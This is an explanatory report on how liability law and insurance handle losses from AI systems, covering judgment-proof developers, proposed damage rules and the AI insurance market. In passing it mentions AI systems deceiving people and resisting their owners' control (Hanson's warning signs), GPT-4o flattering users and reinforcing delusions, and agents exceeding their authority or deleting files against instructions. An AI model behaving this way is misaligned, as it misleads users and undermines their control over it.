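By the end of October 2026, the trust for victims of the PG&E fires had paid $13.96 billion on awards of $19.57 billion (Fire Victim Trust, 2026). Almost eight years after the last of the fires, its 66,530 eligible claimants had received $5.6 billion less in total than they were awarded. "In bankruptcy, no one gets 100%," the trustee, Cathy Yanni, told claimants who had expected full payment.

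PG&E's low share price caused much of the early delay. In mid-2021 the shares traded at around $10 and had to reach about $14 for the settlement to be worth $13.5 billion, according to United Policyholders' *After years of deadly fires, PG&E again vows to do better*. By the end of June 2021 the trust had paid out only $436.4 million. The price later rose, and the trust sold its last shares in December 2023. There was still a shortfall, mainly because the claims were about 45 per cent larger than the settlement.

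Victims of an AI accident might do worse than PG&E's victims if they were also compensated with shares. PG&E's customers still needed electricity and most could not buy it from another network, so there was good reason to expect its shares to recover. An AI developer's customers could leave, and the value of the victims' shares would depend on the commercial success of the company that had harmed them.

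### Why a company that cannot pay takes too little care

The limit on what a company can lose also affects how careful it is before any accident. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out the effect with a simple model. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *H* the harm if one happens. Society does best when the company chooses the *x* that minimises

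x + p(x)H

At that point, one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. But suppose that the company has assets *A*, which are less than *H*. It can lose no more than *A*, so under strict liability it minimises

x + p(x)A

A company with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as it would a $30,000 one. It therefore spends too little on precautions, and a company with few enough assets spends nothing. Such companies may also go ahead with activities they should have abandoned. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

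Suppose an AI developer has $50 billion, is strictly liable for accidents, and faces a 1 per cent chance per year of one that costs $200 billion. A safety measure costing $1 billion a year would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent. On average, it would save society $1.6 billion a year (0.8 per cent of $200 billion), which is more than it costs. But the developer can lose only the $50 billion it has, so the measure would save it just $0.4 billion a year, and it declines. The measure would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $125 billion to lose.

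If the developer also has $100 billion of insurance that pays first, then after an accident the insurer pays $100 billion, the developer loses its $50 billion, and the remaining $50 billion of the victims' losses goes uncompensated. A premium equal to the insurer's expected loss is $1 billion a year without the measure and $0.2 billion with it. The table gives the yearly costs, including the $1 billion for the measure.

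| Who is counting | Without the measure | With the measure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion | Adopt |
| Developer without insurance | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | Decline |
| Developer whose premium reflects the measure | $1.5 billion | $1.3 billion | Adopt |
| Developer with a flat $1 billion premium | $1.5 billion | $2.1 billion | Decline |

The insurance makes the developer more careful only if the insurer can see whether the developer has taken the safety measure and charges less if it has. Shavell (2005) reached the same result for legally required insurance in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. The developer would not buy this cover voluntarily, because its cheapest option with insurance costs $1.3 billion a year and going without costs $0.5 billion. It would lose its $50 billion in a catastrophe with or without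 insurance, so the whole premium goes toward protecting the victims.

Insurance that pays before the developer does could weaken the developer's incentive to avoid smaller accidents, an effect called moral hazard. The insured developer would pay nothing directly for a $40 billion accident. If the insurance paid only after the developer had used up its own assets, the developer would pay the full $40 billion. According to Trout, the law professor Gabriel Weil prefers the second arrangement.

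Negligence gives a stronger incentive than strict liability because a company that takes the required care owes nothing. If courts treated the $1 billion measure as the required care, a developer would adopt it once it had $100 billion at stake, compared with $125 billion under strict liability. A developer with $50 billion at stake would not adopt it under either rule.

### How well the model fits AI developers

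Good evidence supports the model for smaller companies. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied Texas oil and gas producers after the state began to require financial guarantees against environmental damage. About 6 per cent of them left the market almost immediately, mostly small firms with worse environmental records. Environmental damage then fell sharply. However, a frontier developer may have a great deal to lose beyond its current assets, unlike a small driller.

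Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, found that insolvency can sometimes make a company more careful. If a company is going to lose everything in an accident anyway, money that it has already spent on safety is money that the victims would otherwise have taken. They bear part of the cost of its care. A company that pays for care in cash therefore minimises

x + p(x)(A − x)

In the example, this discount equals the 0.2 per cent chance of an accident multiplied by $1 billion, or $2 million a year. That is far too little to change the decision. The discount could matter to a company that expects an accident every few years, but it is very small for rare catastrophes.

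Future profits matter much more. Evans and Gilpatric, two economists whose work Trout discusses, point out that the owners of a failed company lose its future profits as well as its current assets. If those profits are worth $100 billion, the owners in the example have $150 billion at stake. The measure then saves them $1.2 billion a year, so they adopt it. This is a serious problem for the simple model, because most of a leading developer's value lies in future profits. But PG&E's shareholders kept part of their company, so owners may not expect an accident to cost them everything.

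The wish to survive can also make a company less careful. A start-up that is more likely to fail by running out of money or falling behind a rival than by causing a catastrophic loss may see safety spending as another threat to its survival. Trout thinks many AI start-ups were in this position in 2025. Anthropic's new cash makes it much less likely to run out of money soon, but it could still fall behind.

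Trout considers competition and overconfidence more important than insolvency. He had already warned in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the risks. A year later he guessed that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident. He also points to reports of rushed safety tests and to a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey suggests that companies do too little on safety, but it can't separate the effect of competition from that of limited assets.

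Overconfidence could also lead the developer in the example to reject the measure. Suppose it could pay the full $200 billion, but believes that the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and that the measure would cut the risk to 0.02 per cent. It would expect to save $0.16 billion a year and would decline. Here, underestimating the risk tenfold weakens the incentive to adopt the measure more than having only a quarter of the necessary assets does. Competition could have a similar effect. If the measure delayed a new model and cost the developer $2 billion in sales to rivals, the developer would refuse it even if it could pay in full and judged the risk correctly.

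Trout's ranking depends partly on the size of the loss. His test uses a loss of $20 billion. If the loss were $200 billion, limited assets would matter for nearly all developers, although competition and overconfidence would remain.

Expected government help can weaken the incentive further. Suppose the owners in the example think there is an even chance that the government would rescue the company and let them keep their $50 billion. Their expected loss in an accident then falls to $25 billion, and the measure saves them only $0.2 billion a year. Trout also counts less obvious help, such as cheap loans, government contracts and emergency services that the company doesn't pay for. His brief look at Deepwater Horizon suggested that BP received little of it. He also notes that a disaster could lead to strict new rules instead of a rescue, and a developer that feared such rules would have a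 reason to be careful.

### Changing who is liable, and for how much

If a developer can't pay for the largest accidents, courts could charge it more for smaller ones. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes allowing punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that reveals a risk of a harm too large to insure. Suppose a certain kind of failure causes 1,000 incidents costing $100 million each for every catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The developer would pay an extra $1 billion for each small incident ($1 trillion divided by 1,000), for a total of $1.1 billion. A large company can afford that, so it has a reason to prevent this kind of failure long before a catastrophe.

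The main difficulty is the figure of 1,000, because a jury would have to estimate how often a failure leads to a disaster that has never happened. A tenfold error in the estimate would change the award tenfold. American law would also have to change, since courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional, and the award in this example is ten times. But in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) the court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's conduct could have caused much greater harm. The scheme also has no effect if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

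The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a more mechanical version in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is slang for an AI system that rapidly improves itself until nobody can control it. Hanson would make developers strictly liable for

damages = (M + H) × F^N

where *H* is the harm, *M* is a fixed extra amount and *F* is a multiplier greater than 1. *N* counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, among them self-improvement, deception and resistance to the owner's control. If *M* and *H* are both $10 million, *F* is 2 and four signs are present, the developer owes $320 million.

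A court applying this formula would not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but a legislature would have to choose *F*. When all eight signs are present, the formula multiplies damages by 256 if *F* is 2 and by 390,625 if *F* is 5. The smaller multiplier might be too low to deter a rich developer, while the larger could bankrupt it over a minor incident. Some of the signs are also hard to define. Many ordinary AI agents already perform a wide range of tasks, and lawyers could argue for years about whether a system had "deceived" anyone.

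*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) proposes that shareholders pay whatever damages the company cannot, in proportion to their holdings. If a developer left $50 billion unpaid, an investor with 1 per cent of the shares would owe $500 million, and one with a millionth of them would owe $50,000. No shareholder would have to cover what another failed to pay. Investors would presumably pay less for shares in a dangerous company, which would give its managers a reason to make it safer before any accident.

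Grundfest (1992) objected that the shares would move to investors whom American courts could not reach. A foreign fund with no American assets could ignore the liability, so it could pay more for the shares than an American pension fund could. The share price might then barely reflect the danger, and victims would have few shareholders to collect from. Hansmann and Kraakman partly anticipated such moves by placing liability on whoever held shares when the claims became foreseeable, but investors could still escape it by selling before an accident.

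Until 1931, California made shareholders liable for their proportional share of corporate debts. Weinstein (2003) found no clear change in the share prices of Californian companies when the rule ended, which could mean that investors had considered the liability harmless or that creditors had rarely managed to enforce it. Enforcement would be easier against a developer with a few large American owners. Anthropic's shareholders Amazon and Google, for example, could not easily move their businesses out of reach of an American court. They could sell their shares, but stakes that large would need buyers willing to take on the same liability.

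## What insurance can AI companies and their customers buy?

Insurance can bring in outside money without making shareholders liable for a company's debts. As of the end of 2026, a frontier developer can apparently buy a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI risks. A deployer can buy up to about $50 million under a policy that explicitly covers AI, and its older policies may also pay for some AI losses. Many insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from those older policies, but so far they have made limited use of that permission.

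### What frontier developers can buy

The best public figure for a developer's AI cover comes from the Financial Times, which reported on 8 October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the insurance broker Aon. Dey relayed that another person told the newspaper the amount was significantly lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses from the lawsuits against OpenAI. Anthropic's copyright settlement, at $1.5 billion, was five times the $300 million figure.

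OpenAI may have other insurance that would pay for some AI claims. Brokers said in October 2026 that AI companies hold the usual corporate policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. The $300 million figure is also more than a year old, so OpenAI's cover may have changed.

In the same article, George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, says that the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but nobody sells it. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said in 2025 that insurers lacked enough capacity for model providers. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, reports that he also thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. Both men would probably earn more if larger policies existed, which makes their statements fairly credible.

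Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage Marsh Risk, agrees there is too little capacity but says this is changing. Even a small policy can help a developer reassure investors and regulators, because it shows that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted part of it.

### Policies that name AI

Affirmative cover explicitly includes AI losses and states when the insurer pays. According to CSIS, the highest limits in this market are $25 million to $50 million per customer. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, said in October 2026 that it offered up to $50 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has the same maximum. Armilla AI (2026), which sells cover backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026.

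The policies differ considerably in who can buy them and what triggers a payment:

| Policy | Main buyers | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure, since 2018 | Companies with a defined AI system whose performance Munich Re can measure | The system performs worse than an agreed target |
| AXA XL add-on to a cyber policy, October 2024 | Companies developing or deploying their own generative AI models | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, or violations of the EU AI Act |
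| Armilla, April 2025 | Companies from growing AI firms to very large corporations | Claims over model errors, harmful outputs or agent failures; some regulatory investigations |
| Testudo, January 2026 | Medium-sized and large businesses using generative AI | A lawsuit, under a claims-made policy |
| HSB, a Munich Re company, March 2026 | Small and medium-sized businesses | Injury, property damage or advertising claims linked to AI |
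| Cowbell, from January 2027 | Smaller American businesses using AI agents | A defined "AI Incident" |

Munich Re's policy works somewhat like a guarantee. Suppose a lender and Munich Re agree that a mortgage-screening tool should make errors in no more than 5 per cent of cases. If it makes errors in 8 per cent, the policy pays for the shortfall as agreed, and nobody has to prove negligence. Testudo's policy instead requires a lawsuit. "Claims-made" means the claim must arrive while the policy is in force, although the mistake behind it may be older. A deployer that drops such a policy could therefore lose cover for undiscovered mistakes.

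Cowbell's policy covers both the customer's liability to others and the customer's own losses. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), an AI Incident can occur when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces unsafe output. The policy may then pay to investigate the incident, replace money the agent sent to a fraudster, or cover usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop. It may also pay damages for discrimination, copyright infringement or injury.

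Other insurers have added AI cover to existing products. CFC, a specialist insurer in London, wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026. QBE added cover for fines under the EU AI Act, but only for customers that can show they followed the Act's governance rules. AIUC, whose customers include the voice-generation company ElevenLabs, ties its cover to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1.

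A separate AI policy can create disputes about which insurer should pay. An agent might leak passwords by mistake, for example, and a criminal might then use them to steal data. Chaucer and Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026) describes a package that sets rules in advance for dividing such a loss. The package provides at least $25 million for all AI claims together and a separate $10 million for cyber losses, so a large AI claim cannot use up the money for a later ransomware attack.

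Affirmative policies also have gaps. Bloomberg Law warned in November 2026 that some cover a model only if it is listed in the policy and used for its declared purpose. If the supplier replaces that model with a newer version, the deployer may have to check that it is still insured. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. That exclusion could remove most of the cover for a large language model, since even its developer cannot fully explain its answers. AXA XL's product excludes companies that only use an outside service such as ChatGPT, though CSIS considers these companies the most likely to need cover.

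### Silent cover

Most AI cover today comes from ordinary business policies that neither name nor exclude AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026 that Aon puts this "silent cover" at more than 90 per cent of insured AI risks. Trout and colleagues gave a similar share for AI agents alone in July, according to CSIS. Both figures are shares of insured AI risk, not of all AI risk. They are probably rough, because Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, found in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model or price AI risks.

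Which policy pays depends on the harm. Childress (2026), in *“A-Eye” On Coverage*, gives several examples:

- a general or product liability policy may cover an accident involving an autonomous vehicle;
- employment practices insurance may pay when an AI hiring tool discriminates;
- directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance may cover a claim that managers exaggerated what their AI could do;
- cyber or property insurance may pay when an AI failure interrupts business.

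The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, published a less reassuring analysis in October 2025. It compared 14 types of AI loss with eight kinds of business insurance, making 112 combinations. Cover was available in 13, limited in 9 and excluded in the other 90. CSIS treats this as a map of missing cover, but the count exaggerates the problem because different policies are meant to cover different losses, and a company needs only one to pay for each loss. If exactly one kind of policy covered each type of loss, 98 of the 112 combinations would still be exclusions. The more serious finding is that some of the losses fall outside every ordinary policy.

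Older exclusions can also block an AI claim. In November 2026 Bloomberg Law advised policyholders to worry more about older exclusions than about the new AI exclusions, which insurers had rarely used. For instance, a general liability policy that excludes professional services might not pay if a chatbot gives a customer bad financial advice.

Older policy wording is even harder to apply to autonomous agents. CSIS cites advice that security managers check how their cyber and technology policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, a policy that covers users' mistakes may not cover an agent's mistake.

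### How Meta's cover failed

A Delaware ruling from February 2026 shows how a company can discover too late that a general policy doesn't cover a new kind of harm. Meta wanted its liability insurers to pay for its defence against lawsuits from families, schools and states, which claimed that its social media products harmed young people. Its policies covered harm caused by accidents and had no exclusion written for such claims.

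The court decided that the insurers did not have to defend Meta. It reasoned that the lawsuits described deliberate product design decisions, so the alleged harm did not result from an accident. Some claimants had also alleged negligence, but this did not change the outcome. An insurer's duty to defend is usually broader than its duty to pay damages, because it depends on what claimants allege, not on what they later prove. The ruling therefore made it very unlikely that those policies would pay any damages.

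An AI developer could face the same argument. A family might claim that a developer knew its chatbot encouraged emotional dependence and released it anyway. That allegation could help the family win punitive damages, but it could also give the insurer a reason not to pay. The ruling is less worrying for a deployer whose agent deletes a customer's files against instructions, since that looks much more like an accident. Courts in other states may read the same words differently.

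### The new exclusions

Verisk, an American data company, owns the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the standard forms that most American business insurers use. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of them:

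- **CG 40 47** removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy when they arise out of generative AI.
- **CG 40 48** removes only personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation and some copyright claims over advertisements.
- **CG 35 08** removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and completed work.

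A business with CG 40 48 would therefore lose cover if its chatbot defamed a competitor, but keep it if the chatbot's instructions caused a fire. With CG 40 47, it would lose cover in both cases. According to aicentral, the first two forms define generative AI broadly enough to include automated decision-making tools.

The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed a much broader exclusion, which would apply to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including claims over products that merely incorporate it. CSIS points out that the insurer could invoke the exclusion if a claimant merely alleged that the company used AI. If a customer sued a furniture shop over a collapsing chair and wrongly claimed that AI had designed it, the shop might have to pay for its own defence.

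Small differences in wording matter in other exclusions too. Bloomberg Law contrasts exclusions of claims "for" a kind of loss with broader exclusions of claims "arising out of" AI output. Suppose a delivery driver follows a route that a chatbot suggested and hits a cyclist. The cyclist's claim is for careless driving, but an insurer with the broader wording might argue that the claim also arose out of the chatbot's answer.

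Some insurers still cover AI losses but set a much lower limit for them. A business with $10 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for AI losses. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that business owners may believe they have renewed last year's insurance when its AI cover has narrowed or disappeared.

### Filing an exclusion and using it

ISO or an insurer writes an exclusion, and the insurer files it with a state regulator. If the regulator approves it, the insurer can add it to a customer's policy, usually at renewal. The customer loses money only if a claim then falls within the exclusion.

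Most of the alarming numbers on AI exclusions concern the early stages, when insurers file for exclusions and regulators approve them. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. That averages about 48 per state, so the total is large mainly because insurers must file in each state separately. On 23 April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

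None of these figures shows how many customers have lost cover. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. An AIG spokesman later said that the company automatically adopts ISO's standard forms, which he called common practice. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed in July 2026, expected insurers to start using the filed exclusions soon, but said the extent might not be clear until policies came up for renewal. In November Bloomberg Law still described the rollout as limited.

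The filings matter mainly because they let insurers act quickly after a large AI loss. Dozens of insurers could add exclusions they have already prepared, and many businesses could lose cover for AI losses within a year as their policies expire. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar exclusions will spread from general liability to D&O, professional liability and fiduciary insurance.

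Exclusions for agentic AI may come next. ISO confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting them, according to CSIS. In October a Verisk spokeswoman said only that the company was considering them.

### Marsh's letter to insurers

In October 2026 Studer wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI risks would be a "backward step" because it would make cover less certain and cause more disputes. He said that Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, would advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer imposed AI exclusions. In the letter, which the Wall Street Journal reviewed, he also accepted that AI agents and autonomous decisions created some new risks that brokers, insurers and clients would have to manage together.

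Studer's main argument is that AI is often only one cause of a familiar loss. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports his view that insurers will find it impossible to separate AI from the other causes. In the delivery accident, for example, if the driver was tired, the road was wet and a chatbot chose the route, an AI exclusion could lead to a long dispute over an accident that motor or liability insurance would otherwise cover. Studer also sees a second group of risks that expose gaps in existing products, and he is unsure whether any risk is entirely new to insurance.

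Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, told investors in mid-October that the company was not trying to "poke insurers". He said there had been very few claims so far and that the industry needed to understand how AI risks could add up. Marsh represents insurance buyers and earns money by arranging their policies, so it has an interest in broad cover. The small number of claims is only weak support for broad cover, since insurers worry mainly about large losses that have not happened yet.

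AIG's remark about adopting standard forms explains its filings but doesn't rebut Marsh's argument. The insurers' best counterargument came months before the letter, when Piers Tuggey, head of cyber at Chaucer, said at the launch of its joint package with Armilla AI that AI could distort types of insurance that had never been priced for it. If an insurer covers AI in every policy without charging for it, customers that use little AI may subsidize those that use it heavily. A separate policy avoids this, but only for customers who can find and afford one.

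### How contracts move the loss

A deployer's contract will usually prevent it from recovering its uninsured losses in full from the company that supplied the model. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. Anthropic and other model providers offer comparable terms, according to CSIS. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, says suppliers typically give no warranty of the model's performance, so the customer may struggle to recover even the capped amount.

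Copyright is the main exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against certain intellectual property claims, and the 12-month cap does not apply. These promises usually have conditions, such as requiring the customer to keep the supplier's filters on. They do not cover injury, discrimination, defamation, fraud, cyberattacks or regulatory fines.

Suppliers have a reasonable case for the cap. A developer that charges a small business a few thousand dollars cannot see everything the business does with the model, and could not charge so little if it had to pay for every resulting accident. But the customer often cannot judge the model's defects. CSIS says even large companies accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a handful of developers sell frontier models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in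 December 2025 that standard UK contracts also move liability away from large AI suppliers.

### A $5 million claim against a small deployer

Suppose a small retailer sells gas heaters and pays $60,000 a year for a model that answers customers' questions. The model gives a family the wrong installation instructions, and the resulting fire injures them. A court holds the retailer liable for $5 million. The retailer has $500,000 of assets and a general liability policy with a $1 million limit. The figures in the table exclude retentions and legal fees, and are based on the assumption that the model's supplier pays its full liability cap.

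| Retailer's insurance | Insurer pays | Supplier pays | Retailer pays | Family's unpaid damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General liability policy, silent on AI | $1,000,000 | $60,000 | $500,000 | $3,440,000 |
| Same policy with CG 40 47 | $0 | $60,000 | $500,000 | $4,440,000 |
| Same policy with CG 40 47, plus an AI policy with a $3 million limit | $3,000,000 | $60,000 | $500,000 | $1,440,000 |

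The supplier pays 1.2 per cent of the claim in every case. If the retailer had become a customer only three months before the fire, the cap would be $15,000. The exclusion, CG 40 47, costs the retailer nothing extra here, because the retailer loses everything it owns either way, but the family loses another $1 million. If the claim were $1 million, however, the retailer would survive without the exclusion and probably go bankrupt with it.

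If the $5 million claim came instead from a photographer whose pictures the model had copied, the supplier's copyright promise could cover the whole amount, and the retailer might pay nothing.

The family can also sue the developer directly. The family never signed the contract, so the $60,000 cap does not limit its claim, but it has to prove that the developer was negligent or sold a defective product. Suppliers' contracts can require customers to reimburse them for such claims, so the developer may then try to recover the money from the retailer, though it would recover little if the retailer is bankrupt.

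The cap becomes much more valuable to the developer when one defect affects many customers. If 10,000 retailers each faced a $5 million claim, the claims would total $50 billion, but the developer would owe the retailers at most $600 million under their contracts. The injured families would have a strong reason to sue the developer for the rest.

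## Why do insurers stop short of catastrophic losses?

Insurers keep their AI limits low mainly because of accumulation risk. An insurer needs enough capital to survive a year in which one defect produces thousands of claims, and that capital can cost several times as much as the expected claims. Insurers also have very little evidence of how often such years would occur, so they try to exclude the failures that could spread most widely.

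### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, applies them to generative AI and concludes that it violates three under traditional insurance models: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry.

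| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Problem with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance, in a fairly predictable pattern | Failures are hard to predict, especially if nobody has validated the system |
| Maximum possible loss (violated) | A worst case that it can afford | One failure could disrupt many companies or a critical sector such as health care |
| Average loss (violated) | A moderate cost per incident | Fines and reputational damage can make incidents very expensive |
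| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate how often they occur | Data are scarce, though losses should become frequent enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry (violated) | Nearly as much knowledge of the risk as the customer has | Insurers struggle to check how customers use and control AI |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers claims and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, perhaps beyond what small businesses can pay |
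| Acceptable limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Insuring harmful or biased content may be unacceptable |
| Legality | Clear and stable law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

CSIS lists loss frequency as a failed criterion in one passage and average loss in another, but Jia and colleagues name average loss in their own summary. They also describe the ratings as subjective. Insurance can still be possible when a criterion fails, because a policy limit caps the insurer's loss on each policy, though it doesn't limit how many policies pay out at once.

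The problem with average loss may be smaller than it looks from CSIS's examples. These range from C$812 for Air Canada's invented refund policy to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement, with a $25 million deepfake fraud at the engineering firm Arup and a $110 million defamation claim against Google in between. CSIS attributes all four to systems that confidently generate false content, but at least two had different causes. Criminals deliberately faked Arup's executives, and Anthropic paid for using pirated books. An insurer would price these different kinds of loss as separate risks, each likely to have a much narrower range.

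Insurers' lack of information is a more serious problem. According to CSIS, when the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the Lloyd's insurance market in mid-2025, most answers rested on opinion because insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters (the people who decide which risks to accept) thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five said it had mature controls for autonomous agents.

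An insurer that cannot tell careful customers from careless ones has to charge both the same price. Suppose careful businesses lose $10,000 a year on average and careless ones lose $50,000. With equal numbers of each, the insurer must charge at least $30,000 to cover its claims. The careful businesses may then go without cover, leaving the insurer with customers who cost it $50,000 each. Economists call this adverse selection. Jia and colleagues found a hint of it in a survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses. Firms that used generative AI most often, or had suffered severe failures, showed more interest in cover, though they may just have more to insure.

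### Why selling more policies does not help

Suppose an insurer sells AI policies with a $10 million limit to 10,000 retailers, and each retailer has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing the full amount. If *N* is the number of policies, *p* the chance of a loss and *L* the limit, the insurer's expected claims are

N × p × L = 10,000 × 0.01 × $10 million = $1 billion

The standard deviation measures how far the total typically strays from that average:

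standard deviation = L × √( N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ] )

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the losses on any two policies. If the losses are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the standard deviation is about $0.1 billion, so the insurer will very rarely pay more than $1.3 billion in a year. If *ρ* is 0.1, the standard deviation is about $3.1 billion.

In this example, a correlation of 0.1 means that when one retailer suffers a loss, the chance that any given other retailer suffers one in the same year rises from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. In the first section's example, where one defect hit every customer, the correlation was 1.

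| Number of policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if correlation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $10 million | $33 million |
| 10,000 | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $100 billion | $1 billion | $315 billion |

When losses are independent, selling more policies reduces the standard deviation of total claims from 100 per cent of expected claims to 1 per cent. But if losses have a correlation of 0.1, it never falls below about 315 per cent, however many policies the insurer sells.

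A long run of good years with an occasional terrible one can produce this correlation. In 99 years out of 100, about 0.7 per cent of the retailers claim and the insurer pays about $0.7 billion. In the other year, a shared defect causes about 32 per cent of them to claim and the insurer pays about $32 billion. An insurer that charged only the average payout of $1 billion a year could look very profitable for decades before going bankrupt.

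### What the capital costs

To survive that year, the insurer needs about $31 billion more than its expected claims. Investors who put up this money could lose it, so they want a return. If they want 8 per cent, the capital costs about $2.5 billion a year, or $250,000 per policy. Adding $100,000 for expected claims, the retailer would pay about $350,000. If the losses were independent, $0.3 billion of capital would be ample and would cost $2,400 per policy, so the retailer would pay $102,400 for the same cover.

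For a single very large policy, almost the whole price can be the cost of capital. Suppose a frontier developer wants $10 billion of cover against an event with a 1 per cent chance per year, and the insurer holds the full $10 billion in case it happens:

| Part of the yearly price | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 per cent of $10 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Return on capital | 8 per cent of $10 billion | $0.8 billion |
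| Total, before expenses | | $0.9 billion |

The developer would pay nine times the expected loss. The price might be lower because the insurer can invest the $10 billion in safe bonds. If the bonds yield 4 per cent, investors need only another 4 per cent from the developer, and the price falls to $0.5 billion. That is still five times the expected loss, and a developer with plenty of cash might reasonably prefer to keep the risk.

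Insurers can charge much less when the same capital backs several unrelated risks. Suppose $10 billion backs ten independent risks of this kind, such as an earthquake in Japan and a hurricane in Florida. The premium for each risk then has to cover only a tenth of the cost of the capital, so it falls from $0.9 billion to $0.18 billion. The insurer would be unable to pay every claim only about once in 230 years, when two disasters happened in the same year.

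AI risks may be harder to add to such a collection. Jia and colleagues warn that AI losses could affect many kinds of insurance at the same time. A serious failure could also lower the value of technology shares that the insurer owns, leaving it with less money just when it needed more.

The cost of capital also means that better estimates of the probability would not reduce the price by much. If the chance of the $10 billion loss were 0.1 per cent, the total price would be $0.81 billion. If it were 5 per cent, the price would be $1.3 billion, only 60 per cent more for a risk 50 times as likely. An insurer could lower the price far more by showing that the worst case was smaller or unrelated to its other risks.

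### How one failure could reach many customers

The dominance of three model suppliers is the clearest sign that AI losses could be correlated. Trout and colleagues add that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60 per cent of the cloud services that AI agents run on. Popular tools built on the models can also spread a defect. For example, researchers found a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed sensitive customer data.

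The correlation depends on more than market share. Each supplier offers several models that may fail in different ways, and Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a backup from another supplier. A backup helps if a model stops working, but is little use if the model keeps working and gives bad answers that nobody notices. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. OpenAI noticed this fault quickly, but a less obvious one could cause losses for months.

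Businesses with different suppliers can still suffer related losses. A malicious instruction might spread from one agent to another, or agents might amplify a small error by reacting to each other, as trading algorithms have done in stock market crashes. Researchers have demonstrated such failures in experiments, but none has caused a catastrophic loss. A court ruling could also make thousands of existing policies more expensive for insurers at once. Trout and colleagues partly blame unexpected changes in the law for the near-collapse of American liability insurance in the 1980s.

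They judge that accumulation risk from AI is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but expect this to change quickly. They advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model suppliers until they can model them. This is sensible for an insurer, but it leaves uninsured the losses most likely to become catastrophic. According to CSIS, Kevin Kalinich of Aon thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but said they could not afford one supplier's mistake turning into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

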